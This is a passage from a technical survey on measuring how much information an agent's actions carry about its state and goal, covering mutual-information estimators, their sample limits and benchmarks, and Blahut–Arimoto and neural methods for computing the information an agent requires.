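One might hope for a cleverer formula that avoids both the ceiling and the variance. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that none exists if it is to come with a guarantee. Let B be any procedure that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and N ≥ 50 independent samples, with a probability of at least 0.96,

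B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

The limit is 27 bits for 1,024 samples and 47 bits for a million. Seven torques with 256 levels each can carry at most 56 bits, and an investigator would need at least 22 million independent samples to certify that much.

The proof uses the fact that, for discrete variables, mutual information is at most the entropy H(X), so a guaranteed lower bound on the information is also one on the entropy. Continuous variables reduce to this case because their mutual information is the supremum over all ways of binning both variables. A distribution with very many values can be altered by keeping its kN² most probable values, for some constant k, and spreading the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. The altered distribution has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however large the original entropy was. Under both distributions, each of the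 rare values is so improbable that a sample of N will hardly ever contain one twice, as in the birthday problem. As long as none repeats, the pattern of repetitions in the sample is equally likely under both distributions. A procedure whose lower bound is guaranteed for the altered distribution must therefore also give a bound below ln(2kN²) for the original. With k = 74, this limit is about 2 ln N + 5.

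McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original MINE paper's proof that the number of samples needed for accurate estimates grows only polynomially. The proof applies a standard inequality to the scores instead of to their exponentials.

The theorem applies only to lower bounds that hold for every distribution with high confidence. It does not apply to an estimator that assumes the data are normally distributed, or that the dependence runs through a few hidden dimensions, as long as the assumption is true. It also does not apply to estimators that offer no guarantee, such as the one McAllester and Stratos propose, which fits one model of X alone and another of X given Y, then subtracts the second model's prediction loss from the first's. For small action sets the limit hardly matters, because even at N = 50 it is 18.5 bits, while an Atari agent with 18 joystick actions cannot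 use more than 4.17 bits.

### Tests with known answers

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares seven estimators, three of them critic-based, on data with known mutual information.

Nearest-neighbour estimators need no training. For each recorded input-action pair, KSG (after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) finds a nearby pair, then separately counts how many inputs and how many actions lie within the same distance. Low counts indicate strong dependence. WKL estimates the entropies from distances between neighbours, then combines those estimates.

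Diffusion-based estimators add noise to the action step by step and train a network to predict the direction in which to remove it. The network does this once with the input x and once without. If x is informative, the two predictions differ, and the differences add up to the mutual information:

I(X;A) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² × mean of ‖ s(aₜ|x) − s(aₜ) ‖² dt

Here aₜ is the action after noise has been added for time t, g(t) sets the rate of the noise, and s is the network's prediction. This version, MINDE-C, adds noise to only one variable, while MINDE-J adds it to both. For MINDE-C, Foresti and colleagues recommend adding noise to the smaller variable. That suits agents, whose actions usually have far fewer dimensions than their camera images.

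The benchmark has two kinds of test. In one, Foresti and colleagues start with numerical variables whose dependence is known and distort each by a reversible map, which leaves the true information unchanged. In the other, they draw a pair of labels or brightness levels that share a known amount of information, then replace each with a random image of that class or brightness. Most true values range from 0 to 10 nats (14.4 bits), but a test that increases the dimension goes up to 128 nats (185 bits). The average estimates for normally distributed data, converted to bits, are as follows.

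| Estimator | 1 dimension, 100,000 pairs | 4 dimensions, 100,000 pairs | 4 dimensions, 1,000 pairs | 64 dimensions, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 184.7 |
| InfoNCE | 2.6 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| MINE | 2.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| NWJ | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| KSG | 2.9 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| WKL | 2.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 87.6 |
| MINDE-C | 2.8 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 143.7 |
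| MINDE-J | 2.8 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 148.8 |

InfoNCE stops at 9.0 bits, the maximum for a batch of 512. The critic-based estimates barely change between 1,000 and 100,000 pairs, so more data would not have improved them. Individual WKL runs vary by tens of bits in 8 or more dimensions, although the method's overall results look reasonable.

Only the diffusion-based estimators give estimates that keep growing with the true value, but those estimates are also the most misleading when there is little data. From 100 pairs, MINDE-C estimates 520 bits when the true value is 11.5. How well these estimators work at 64 dimensions also depends on how the data is distributed. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to be uniformly distributed, without changing the dependence, MINDE-C's estimate fell from 144 bits to 72.

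A policy that maps a continuous state to a discrete action most resembles the test in which one variable is a rounded copy of the other. With 10,000 pairs and a true value of 2.9 bits, KSG and InfoNCE were each off by 0.04 bits, MINE by 0.09, NWJ by 0.10, MINDE-C by 0.22 and MINDE-J by 5. WKL was off by the full 2.9 bits, and its error equalled the true value at every level tested, which makes it unsuitable for discrete actions.

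Another test gives reason for caution about agents that mostly repeat a default action. Most pairs in its data contain the same symbol, and the rest contain one of many others. When the true value was 4.3 bits, InfoNCE's error was 1.5 bits, compared with 0.1 for normally distributed data. Foresti and colleagues explain that the log ratio varies so widely between these pairs that even a perfect critic would give unreliable averages. The right-hand goal at the fork has the same effect on a small scale. For the agent that errs 10% of the time, this goal occurs in a fifth of the episodes but accounts for about 74% of the bits.

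#### Raw images and embeddings

When pairs of handwritten digits share only their class, the true information is at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. At 3.3 bits, the estimates from raw pixels were off by 0.6 bits for MINE, 0.7 for MINDE-C and 2.0 for NWJ. The nearest-neighbour estimators and InfoNCE did not finish in the time allowed. InfoNCE ran out of time because its critic had to process all K² pairs of images in a batch, which a separable critic avoids.

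Foresti and colleagues also tested the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network to recognize the classes, then used its embeddings, which are short vectors that summarize each image. With 16 numbers per image, KSG and all three critic-based estimators came within 0.03 bits of the true value, again 3.3 bits. With 512 numbers, the critic-based estimators stayed within 0.05 bits, KSG did not finish in the time allowed, and the diffusion-based estimators became numerically unstable. Foresti and colleagues report that the critic-based estimators failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels.

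They conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which people had expected to find a good compression by themselves. But the comparison favors compression, because the embedding network had learned to recognize exactly the classes that the paired images shared. An investigator who doesn't know what an agent responds to has no such network. The safest choice then is to compress with the agent's own encoder, provided the rest of the policy receives no other input.

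### A protocol for small samples

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, study how well critics can estimate information when there are fewer samples than dimensions. They assume that the two variables, however many dimensions each has, depend on each other only through a small number of hidden dimensions. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of hidden dimensions, not the number of visible ones. For a simplified model with normally distributed variables, they derive that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows as the square of the number of hidden dimensions divided by the information.

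An agent with few actions partly meets this assumption automatically. If it has four actions, four probabilities capture everything in a camera image that bears on its choice. Learning the map from pixels to those probabilities may still take a lot of data.

The protocol adds three corrections to an ordinary critic.

- *When to stop.* Follow the estimate on test data during training and pick the moment when it peaks. Report the training value from that moment, because the test value is usually too low.
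- *How large a critic.* Start with a separable critic whose encoders output one number each, and increase this until the estimate stops rising.
- *How much bias is left.* Split the data into γ equal parts for γ = 1, 2, …, 10, estimate the information in each part, and plot the average against γ. If the points lie on a line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. If they curve too much even after dropping the smallest parts, report that the estimate failed.

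With only γ = 1 and γ = 2, the last correction reduces to 2 × (estimate from N) − (estimate from N/2), the formula that worked for queried policies. Using more parts provides error bars and shows whether the extrapolation is justified.

In one test, Abdelaleem and colleagues passed 10 hidden variables through random networks to produce two vectors of 500 numbers that shared 4 bits of information. The protocol's estimate was close to 4 bits with only 256 pairs. With 100 hidden variables, it recovered only part of the 4 bits even from about 100,000 pairs, and with 500 it did no better. When the vectors shared 8 bits and there were 10 hidden variables, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the maximum for its batch size of 128, and SMILE greatly overestimated the information as the sample grew. A variant of SMILE stayed accurate. Its encoders output a small cloud of points instead of a single point,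 and a penalty on very narrow clouds makes it harder to memorize individual samples.

For pairs of distorted handwritten digits that shared only their class, the estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was 3.32. For noisy CIFAR-10 images, estimates from critics trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 images, while estimates from critics on top of a pretrained network settled quickly at about 3 bits. This agrees with Foresti and colleagues that a good encoder helps. Abdelaleem and colleagues caution that compressing each variable separately can lose information they share, so it is better to train both encoders together.

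The protocol also improves on an older InfoNCE score by changing the procedure around the critic. In one of the 40 tests that Czyż and colleagues published in 2023, two sets of 50 normally distributed numbers share 2.3 bits. Plain InfoNCE gave an estimate of 2.0 bits, and InfoNCE with the protocol gives 2.31 ± 0.04.

The weakest point is the decision to report a training value. Abdelaleem and colleagues show that the test value is on average below the training value, but this does not show that the training value is below the true value. A critic trained to the limit on a finite sample will overshoot, and only the early stop limits this. The paper reports no significant overshoot in any of its experiments, but states that the argument assumes a nearly optimal critic. A claim that an agent uses at least a given number of bits should rest on the test value from NWJ or InfoNCE, while the extrapolated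 training value is the better estimate of the actual amount.

### Episodes, not steps

The theorems above assume independent samples, but the steps of one episode are not independent. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose which of its two lamps to keep on throughout. The lamps are outside the camera's view, so the images carry no information about which one is on. Each episode takes place in a room with different wallpaper. If the investigator splits the data by step, frames from the same room end up in both the training and the test data. The critic learns which lamp went with which wallpaper, and the test estimate is 1 bit. If the investigator splits by episode instead, the test set contains only rooms the critic has not seen, and the estimate drops to 0 or below.

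When the protocol divides the data into γ parts, each part should consist of whole episodes. When it shuffles data within a batch, the batch should mix steps from many episodes. A batch from a single episode contains only one goal, so every shuffled pair is also a matched pair, and the estimated information about the goal is 0 however well the agent follows that goal.

A log of 200 episodes with 1,000 steps each has 200,000 pairs but only 200 independent draws of the goal, so its effective sample size is much smaller than the number of pairs. A diffusion-based estimator would have plenty of data with 200,000 independent pairs, but 200 would be far too few.

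### Goal information as a difference

Since I(G;A|S) = I(S,G;A) − I(S;A), it can be estimated by training one critic with the goal and one without, then subtracting their estimates. Even if both estimates are valid lower bounds, their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on I(G;A|S). At the junction with two entrances, the true values for an agent that always turns correctly are 1 and 0.278 bits, with a difference of 0.722. Lower bounds of 0.95 and 0.10 give 0.85, which is too high, while lower bounds of 0.70 and 0.27 give 0.43, which is too low.

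An estimator's ceiling makes this worse. Suppose a robot arm uses 12 bits about its state and 2 more about its goal. With a batch of 1,024, InfoNCE estimates at most 10 bits, whether or not the goal is included. If both estimates reach that ceiling, their difference is zero and the arm appears to ignore its goal.

A direct estimate avoids the subtraction. The critic T(s,g,a) receives all three variables, and the investigator shuffles goals only among records with the same state, or draws them from p(g|s) if that is known:

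I(G;A|S) ≥ mean of ln [ e^T(s,g,a) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(s,gⱼ,a) ) ]

The sum runs over K goals, one of which is the agent's own. The estimate is a lower bound on average. It cannot exceed log₂ K, but that limit now needs to be only as large as the goal information, which is 2 bits for the arm. The method works well when the experimenter assigns goals at random in a fixed starting state. It is harder to apply to images that never repeat, because the experimenter then needs a model of p(g|s), and if that model has errors, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

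The fallback is to train two networks to predict the action, one from the state and goal and one from the state alone, and to subtract the first network's average loss on test episodes from the second's. The batch size doesn't cap this estimate, but a poor network without the goal inflates it and a poor network with the goal deflates it. McAllester and Stratos make the same point about their difference of entropies, because each loss is an upper bound on an entropy but the difference between the losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. The difference does correctly measure usable information for the chosen type of network.

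### Choosing an estimator

The action space limits the answer before anyone trains a critic, so it makes sense to start there.

1. Compute the ceiling. For m actions it is log₂ m bits per choice, and for goal information it is also at most H(G). If the actions are continuous, first fix a resolution that the motors or the policy's own noise justify, since otherwise the true value may be infinite. Discard any estimate above the ceiling, whatever its error bars.
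2. If the ceiling is about 5 bits or less, use InfoNCE with a batch whose own ceiling is several bits higher. For an agent that uses 18 joystick actions equally often and without randomness, a batch of 256 and a perfect critic give 4.12 of the 4.17 bits.
3. If the input and the action each consist of no more than about four numbers, run KSG as well. It takes little time and does not depend on training.
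4. If the input is an image, encode it first, preferably with the agent's own encoder, and then apply step 2.
5. If the ceiling is above 10 bits, begin with InfoNCE anyway. An estimate well below log₂ K suggests that the agent uses far less than it could, provided a larger critic doesn't raise it. If the estimate presses against log₂ K, a diffusion-based estimator is the remaining option, with at least 10,000 independent samples and no guarantee.

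Defining the action more coarsely may make diffusion unnecessary. To measure how much the robot arm's behaviour depends on its destination, one can log the waypoints instead of the torques, which lowers the ceiling from 56 bits to 2, a range a small critic can handle.

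## Computing the required information exactly, and where that stops

An investigator who can list every state, goal and action can compute the required information without training an agent, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto developed it in 1972 for communication engineering. For a single decision, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum. It loses much of that guarantee when one decision leads to another, and the lists soon become too long to write down.

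### Utility in place of distortion

Rate–distortion theory deals with compression that loses some detail, such as storing a photograph in a small file. Distortion measures how far the copy Y is from the original X. The rate–distortion function is the smallest I(X;Y) possible when the average distortion must stay at or below a chosen level.

Choosing an action has the same form. The agent's state and goal take the place of the photograph, and the action takes the place of the copy. As van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, put it, distortion becomes the negative of expected utility. For goals, the quantity to minimise is the one that defines relevant goal information:

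I(G;A|S) − β × (average utility)

The difficulty is that I(G;A|S) compares the policy with its own average, so changing the policy also changes what it is compared with. The algorithm treats the two as separate choices. Replacing the averaged policy with any other distribution q(a|s) can only raise the mean divergence, so

I(G;A|S) = minimum over q of the mean of KL( π(·|s,g) ‖ q(·|s) )

The task is now to minimise over π and q together, and either one is easy to find when the other is fixed.

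Suppose q is fixed. Define a new policy by multiplying each probability in q by an exponential weight, with Z(s,g) chosen so that the results sum to 1:

π*(a|s,g) = q(a|s) e^(βU(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g)

Writing out the logarithms for one state and goal, in nats, gives

KL(π‖q) − β Σ π(a|s,g) U(s,g,a) = KL(π‖π*) − ln Z(s,g)

The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when π = π*. That is the first update. The second holds π fixed, in which case the best q is the averaged policy:

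q(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g), summed over goals

Each update lowers the objective or leaves it unchanged. KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments and average utility is linear in the policy, so every local minimum of the objective is a global minimum. For required information about the state, the same updates apply with a single q(a) that is also averaged over states.

### The fork, round by round

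At the fork, a correct turn has weight e^β and a wrong turn has weight 1. Suppose e^β is 9 and q starts evenly split. If the goal is on the left, the weighted values are 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for left and 0.5 for right, so the agent turns left with probability 4.5/5 = 0.9. If the goal is on the right, it turns left with probability 0.1. Under the new averaged policy, the agent turns left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second round starts from this policy.

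| Round | q(left) at the start | Turns left when the goal is left | Turns left when the goal is right | Success rate | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 90.0% | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.962 | 0.240 | 92.2% | 0.341 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.976 | 0.333 | 91.4% | 0.302 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.980 | 0.381 | 90.8% | 0.279 |
| Limit | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.438 | 90.0% | 0.253 |

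The first round produces the familiar agent that errs 10% of the time whatever the goal. Later rounds shift its mistakes toward the rare right-hand goal, until it errs in 43.8% of the episodes with that goal and 1.6% of those with a left-hand goal.

A separate calculation confirms the limit. Under the final policy, a turn in either direction points towards the goal with probability 0.9. H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. An onlooker starts with H(0.2) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the goal and has H(0.1) = 0.469 bits left after seeing the turn, a difference of 0.253 bits.

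Other values of β give the rest of the information–utility curve.

| e^β | Success rate | Required information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 80% | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.253 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.436 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.641 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.722 |

β is also the slope of the curve. At e^β = 9, the slope is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per unit of success, so the next percentage point costs about 0.03 bits. *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) treats the same trade-off from the other direction, as the largest reduction in expected loss that a given number of bits can buy. At the fork, 0.253 bits buy 10 percentage points. The paper extends the alternating updates to other measures of information, provided that a minimum over a second distribution can express them, and derives a condition for reaching the global optimum.

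The starting q must give every action some probability, because an action with probability 0 stays at 0 in every later round. The number of rounds needed depends on β. At e^β = 9, nine rounds bring q(left) within 0.001 of its limit. At e^β = 4, where using the goal only just stops being worthwhile, q(left) is still about half a percentage point short of its limit after 100 rounds. To decide when to stop, one can divide each action's new value of q by its old value. The objective is above its minimum by at most the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, in nats.

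### When one decision leads to another

In a maze, the utility of a step depends on what the agent does next. A step towards a doorway is worth little if the agent then turns round, so the utilities change whenever the policy does. The procedure that Polani and colleagues published in 2006 therefore interleaves the Blahut–Arimoto updates with value iteration, a standard method for computing expected future reward:

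1. Update the policy, using the current utilities and the current q.
2. Update q by averaging the new policy.
3. Recompute the utility of each action as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the utility expected from the next step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
4. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

The argument that ruled out false minima no longer applies, because average utility is not linear in a policy that also determines later rewards. Van Dijk and colleagues use this procedure for goals and note that the policy and utilities in its solution are consistent with each other, but they do not prove that it converges. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* proves convergence for the Blahut–Arimoto scheme inside a related form of value iteration, with an error that shrinks at least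 as fast as 1/M after M rounds. A grid-world test in the same paper supports the convergence of the combined procedure.

The same paper compares this with a common shortcut, which keeps q fixed and uniform. The choice of q matters most when β is small, where neither version of the agent uses the goal at the fork. With a uniform q, the agent turns left or right with equal probability and succeeds half the time, while with the optimised q it always turns left and succeeds 80% of the time.

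### The states move too

The policy also determines which states the agent visits, and so p(s). The 2006 procedure holds p(s) fixed, usually uniform, to stay close to the problem the updates were designed for. Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, also fix p(s), but they add a large penalty that removes unavailable actions from q state by state. Without it, when β is low, the shared q can give probability to an action that is impossible in some states, such as moving into an obstacle.

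Van Dijk and Polani tested what fixing p(s) does. Their agent crosses a grid of 40 × 17 cells from west to east by jumping north-east, east or south-east. It normally loses 1 point per jump, but loses 10 if it falls into open water. A dry path runs along the north, and two paths of lily pads cross the middle. Half of all jumps from a lily pad land one cell too far north or south, so the agent has to track its position closely there. On the dry path, several actions are equally good in each cell.

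With a uniform p(s), the computed curve dipped, as if more information made the agent perform worse. A true information–utility curve can't dip, because allowing more information never rules out a policy. Van Dijk and Polani sampled policies near the suspect solutions and found both better and worse ones, which suggests the algorithm had stopped at saddle points. Even when the algorithm found a good policy, its estimate of the information used was wrong. For the best-performing policy, it computed 0.86 bits per step and a utility of −21.12. When Van Dijk and Polani recomputed both values using the states the agent actually visits, they got 1.07 bits per step and a utility of −19.

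Recomputing p(s) in every round removed the dip and saved 0.03 bits at the best performance. The larger saving came from giving each state an informational cost that includes the future:

L(s) = H(A) − H(A|S = s) + expected L(next state)

The agent then took the dry path whenever it could, whereas the earlier version had been equally likely to choose the northern lily pads. It achieved the same utility with 0.78 bits per step, a quarter less than the earlier version. To use less overall, it used more information in the first five steps, while it was choosing a path.

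This version is still a heuristic. At the lowest values of β it needed slightly more information than the simpler method, and van Dijk and Polani acknowledge that neither method finds the true optimum in every case. But because it finds a policy with a known utility, and its 0.78 bits are computed with that policy's own state distribution, they are an upper limit on the information required for that utility, even without a convergence proof. The original method's 0.86 bits are not an upper limit, because they assume that the agent visits all states equally often, which no agent following that policy does.

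*Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) describes what an exact solution would involve for long-run average cost. It would require solving the problem separately for every possible stable distribution of states, checking that each resulting policy produces the distribution assumed for it, and choosing the best policy that passes. Even a small grid has infinitely many candidate distributions.

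### Information-to-go

Tishby and Polani count information over the whole future. They justify adding up successive decisions by comparing actions with a code. Any junction in a maze can become a roundabout, at which the agent repeatedly chooses between leaving and going on, so a route becomes a string of binary choices. Their information-to-go is named after the "cost-to-go" of control theory. For a state s, an action a and their successors s′ and a′,

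J(s,a) = mean of [ log₂( p(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′) ) + log₂( π(a′|s′) / q(a′) ) + J(s′,a′) ]

Here p̂ is a fixed reference distribution over states, which they take to be uniform, and q is the policy averaged over it. The first term belongs to the environment and measures how strongly the action determines the next state. The second term is the information the agent uses to choose its next action.

The environment's share can be much larger than the agent's. In a deterministic maze with 100 cells, p(s′|s,a) is 1 and p̂(s′) is 0.01, so every step adds 6.64 bits. Ten steps along a corridor add 66.4 bits, even though the agent has no choices to make. Tishby and Polani deliberately include this share because they want to describe the agent and its world as one system. Information-to-go therefore does not measure what the agent itself needs to know, and they leave the calculation for the agent alone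 to later work.

Their algorithm combines information-to-go with Q(s,a), the expected future reward, into F(s,a) = J(s,a) − βQ(s,a). With J converted to nats, the policy update is

π(a|s) = q(a) e^(−F(s,a)) / Z(s)

This is the update used at the fork with −F in place of βU. Tishby and Polani ran it on a maze where each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches the target. At low β, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to arrive, while at high β it took a shortest route. Where several policies were equally good, the algorithm chose the one with the least information-to-go, whereas ordinary value iteration would accept any of them. The calculation converged to a single policy at every finite β. Tishby and Polani expect that the usual Blahut–Arimoto proof can be adapted, possibly without guaranteeing a unique solution, but they leave this for later.

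Two later approaches replace the combined count with information that flows from states to actions. Tiomkin and Tishby combine the recursion for their version of directed information with the one for expected reward. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that minimising full directed information is often computationally intractable, because each term depends on all earlier actions. A practical substitute is to condition on only the last few actions. For a given policy that looks back no further than that, this gives a total at least as high as the full directed information, so its minimum is an upper limit on the directed information required.

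### Six rooms

Van Dijk and colleagues give the fullest worked example for goals. Their agent moves north, east, south or west in a grid world of six rooms connected by doorways. Every empty cell in the rooms is equally likely to be the goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Performance rises steadily with the amount of goal information allowed, and the agent achieves close to 90% of its maximum performance with about half the information that optimal behaviour requires. This result should be compared with what an agent could achieve with no goal information. At the fork, an agent that ignores its goal already succeeds 80% of the time, and using half of the 0.722 bits can raise that to 93%.

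The amount of information the agent needs also varies from place to place. Near the centre of the world the goal could lie in any direction, so the agent needs more information about it than in a remote corner, where most goals lie in the same direction. It often needs less in a doorway than in the neighbouring cells, because only two of the four moves are useful there. It needs the most in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and particularly where paths to different doorways cross.

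These peaks arise because the minimising policy delays commitment. If going north suits every goal and going east suits only some, the agent can go north whatever its goal. It uses the goal to choose only where the routes separate. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that delay can be dangerous, for example when a driver steers into a corner at the last moment, but they assume that the reward already reflects such risks.

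Van Dijk and colleagues then calculated how much of the information the agent needed in each cell was new, given its earlier actions, over sequences of up to five steps. In two of the cells with the highest totals, the agent needed almost the same amount of information overall, but clearly more of it was new in the cell in front of a doorway. Inside a room, the agent has to know where in the room the goal is, but at the doorway it has to know whether to leave. They propose defining a sub-goal as a point where the agent's actions begin to depend on a new part of the goal. This definition identifies doorways and corners without a designer having to declare them important.

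An agent that uses less goal information may need more information about its state, so the algorithm was also run with a weighted sum of both costs. Policies that used more goal information generally used more state information too, but the exact trade-off depended on the weights.

The average over the whole grid probably doesn't reflect where the agent spends its time, because van Dijk and colleagues likely kept the uniform state distribution of the 2006 procedure. A remote corner would then count as much as a busy doorway. Each cell would also be paired with every goal equally often, including goals that would never have brought the agent there. The result would resemble the interventional quantity from the section on queried policies, which measures how behaviour would change if someone replaced the goal.

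### The tables outgrow the computer

The algorithm stores a probability for each action in each combination of state and goal. If every cell could be a goal and the agent had four actions, a world of 680 cells, like the one with the lily pads, would need 680 × 680 × 4 ≈ 1.85 million entries, which a laptop can handle easily.

But each object whose position matters multiplies the number of states. Ten distinct objects, each on any of 100 cells, have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ arrangements. Storing one byte per arrangement would take 100 million terabytes, before adding goals or actions. If the goal is also an arrangement of the ten objects, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations of state and goal.

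Continuous states must first be divided into cells. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells, and halving the interval width multiplies that number by 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

An agent that cannot see its whole situation has to use its history, which grows at every step. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are about 10¹⁶ possible histories after ten steps. Marzen (2024), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states*, reduces this number by grouping histories that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state of the world. The groups keep all the information that matters for reward, so an extended Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can use them in place of individual histories. This method requires a known model of the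 world.

This algorithm may not always reach the global optimum. Marzen claims that it does because the objective is convex in both the agent's sensor and its action policy. But expected reward depends on products of sensor and policy probabilities, so convexity in each one separately would not guarantee a global optimum for both together. In Marzen's example, with 40 groups of histories, 20 world states and 50 actions, one point on the computed surface is out of place after 8,000 iterations, and Marzen suggests the algorithm may not have converged there.

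### A sample in place of the world

One way to shorten the list of states is to use only those the agent has recorded and give each the same probability. *Neural Estimation of the Rate-Distortion Function With Applications to Operational Source Coding* (Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2022) tested this for image compression with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It measured distortion as the squared difference between original and copy. Because nobody can list every possible copy, it allowed only the 60,000 recorded images as copies. The table of probabilities then has 60,000 × 60,000 = 3.6 billion entries.

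The resulting curve is wrong at both ends. Identifying one image out of 60,000 takes log₂(60,000) ≈ 15.87 bits and reproduces it perfectly, so the curve reaches zero distortion at that rate, which is its maximum. Perfect copies of continuous images would require infinitely many bits, and doubling the number of images raises that maximum by only one bit. With zero bits, the best single copy is the average of all the digits, a grey blur, but the algorithm can only use recorded images, so it overestimates the distortion. Between the ends, the curve also doesn't follow the trend of trained compression networks, which is one reason Lei and colleagues replace the list of copies with a neural network.

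This problem is much smaller for an agent with few actions. The actions replace the copies, and the investigator can list them all. With 60,000 images and four actions, the table has 240,000 entries. The required information cannot exceed 2 bits, however many images there are. Sampling still makes the minimum of I(S;A) − β × (average utility) too low on average, because the algorithm fits q to the recorded states. This error has the same upper limit as for queried policies, a negligible 0.000025 nats with 60,000 independent images.

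To compute the required goal information, the investigator has to pair each image with every goal that could occur there, as when querying a policy, and also know the utility of every action under each goal.

For a single decision, such as sorting a parcel from its photograph, those utilities may be known. In a sequence of decisions, the utility of an action depends on the images that would follow it and on what the agent would do in response. Suppose a robot with a camera has always turned left at the fork. Its log contains no image from the right arm, so step 3 of the procedure cannot compute the utility of turning right. Recording more episodes of the same robot would not help. A policy that sometimes turns right would visit different states, and the search for the required information has to consider every such policy.

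## Approximating the required information for neural-network policies

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a list of states and a utility for every action. If only the list is missing, most of the method still works, because sampled states can replace the list. If the utilities depend on later decisions, researchers usually train a policy with a penalty for using information instead. Such a policy shows how few bits are enough for one network, but the task may require far fewer.

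### Single decisions with a few actions

Suppose a robot sorts parcels into four chutes. The state is a photograph of the parcel, the goal is the day's delivery plan, and the investigator knows which chute is correct for each combination. A network q(a|s) sees only the photograph and stands in for the averaged policy. The policy itself needs no network, because the algorithm's first update computes it by multiplying q by e^(βU) and rescaling. Substituting that policy into the objective leaves, in nats,

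F(q) = −mean of ln Z(s,g), where Z(s,g) = Σ q(a|s) e^(βU(s,g,a)), summed over actions

Gradient descent can lower F on batches of photographs. The true I(G;A|S) of the resulting policy is at most its mean divergence from q, so every q gives a point on or above the information–utility curve. At the fork with e^β = 9, the best q assigns probability 0.875 to going left. If training stopped with that probability at 0.8, the policy would succeed 91.7% of the time and its mean divergence from q would be 0.321 bits, though that success rate requires only 0.309 bits.

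If each photograph appears with only one plan, a large network can memorize the correct chute for each photograph, so the policy appears to need no information about the plan. As in the exact method, the investigator should pair every photograph with all the plans that could apply to it, and compute F on photographs not used in training.

If there are too many actions to sum over, the investigator can sample them. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) draws an action from q and accepts it with probability e^(β(U−T)), where T is at least the highest utility available. The accepted actions follow the updated policy, so instead of computing the algorithm's second update, the method changes q slightly to make those actions more likely.

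At the fork, this rule accepts every correct turn and one wrong turn in nine. With the best q, getting an accepted turn takes an average of 1.125 draws when the goal is on the left and 4.5 when it is on the right. The average number of draws is at least e^KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from q in nats, so a policy 10 bits away from q needs an average of at least 1,024 draws per decision. Grau-Moya and Braun tested the method with ten actions and five environments. Their q converged to the Blahut–Arimoto solution, but more slowly when β was high.

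### Three families of neural methods

Wu and colleagues sort the neural methods for rate–distortion problems into variational, critic-based and dual methods. Most come from data compression, but they can be applied to agents in the same way as Blahut–Arimoto.

Variational methods split the policy in two. An encoder e turns the state and goal into a noisy code z, and a decoder turns the code into an action. Training minimizes

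mean of KL( e(z|s,g) ‖ r(z) ) − β × (average utility)

where r is a simple reference distribution, usually a standard normal. The action cannot carry more information than the code, and comparing the code with r instead of its true average can only raise the result. The method therefore bounds the curve from above. This version limits the total information, I(S,G;A). To limit only the goal information, r has to depend on the state.

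Critic-based methods train a policy and a critic against each other:

minimum over policies of the maximum over critics of [ critic's estimate of the information − β × (average utility) ]

Training updates the critic several times for each policy update. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the policy may use more information than necessary and the critic may underestimate how much the policy uses.

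Dual methods minimize F(q), the objective for the parcel robot. For continuous actions, a generator network represents q by turning random numbers into actions. Since F is valid for any q, these methods also bound the curve from above.

| Family | Networks trained | Bounds the curve from above? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | Encoder and decoder | Yes | The reference distribution or the encoder is too simple |
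| Critic-based | Policy and critic | No | The critic underestimates, and training is unstable |
| Dual | Averaged policy only | Yes | Too few sampled actions when the information is high |

Wu and colleagues compared one method from each family on normally distributed data with five dimensions, for which the exact curve is known. All three reproduced the curve's shape, but at high information only the variational method stayed close to it. The test favoured the variational method because the best copies of normal data are also normally distributed, as that method assumes.

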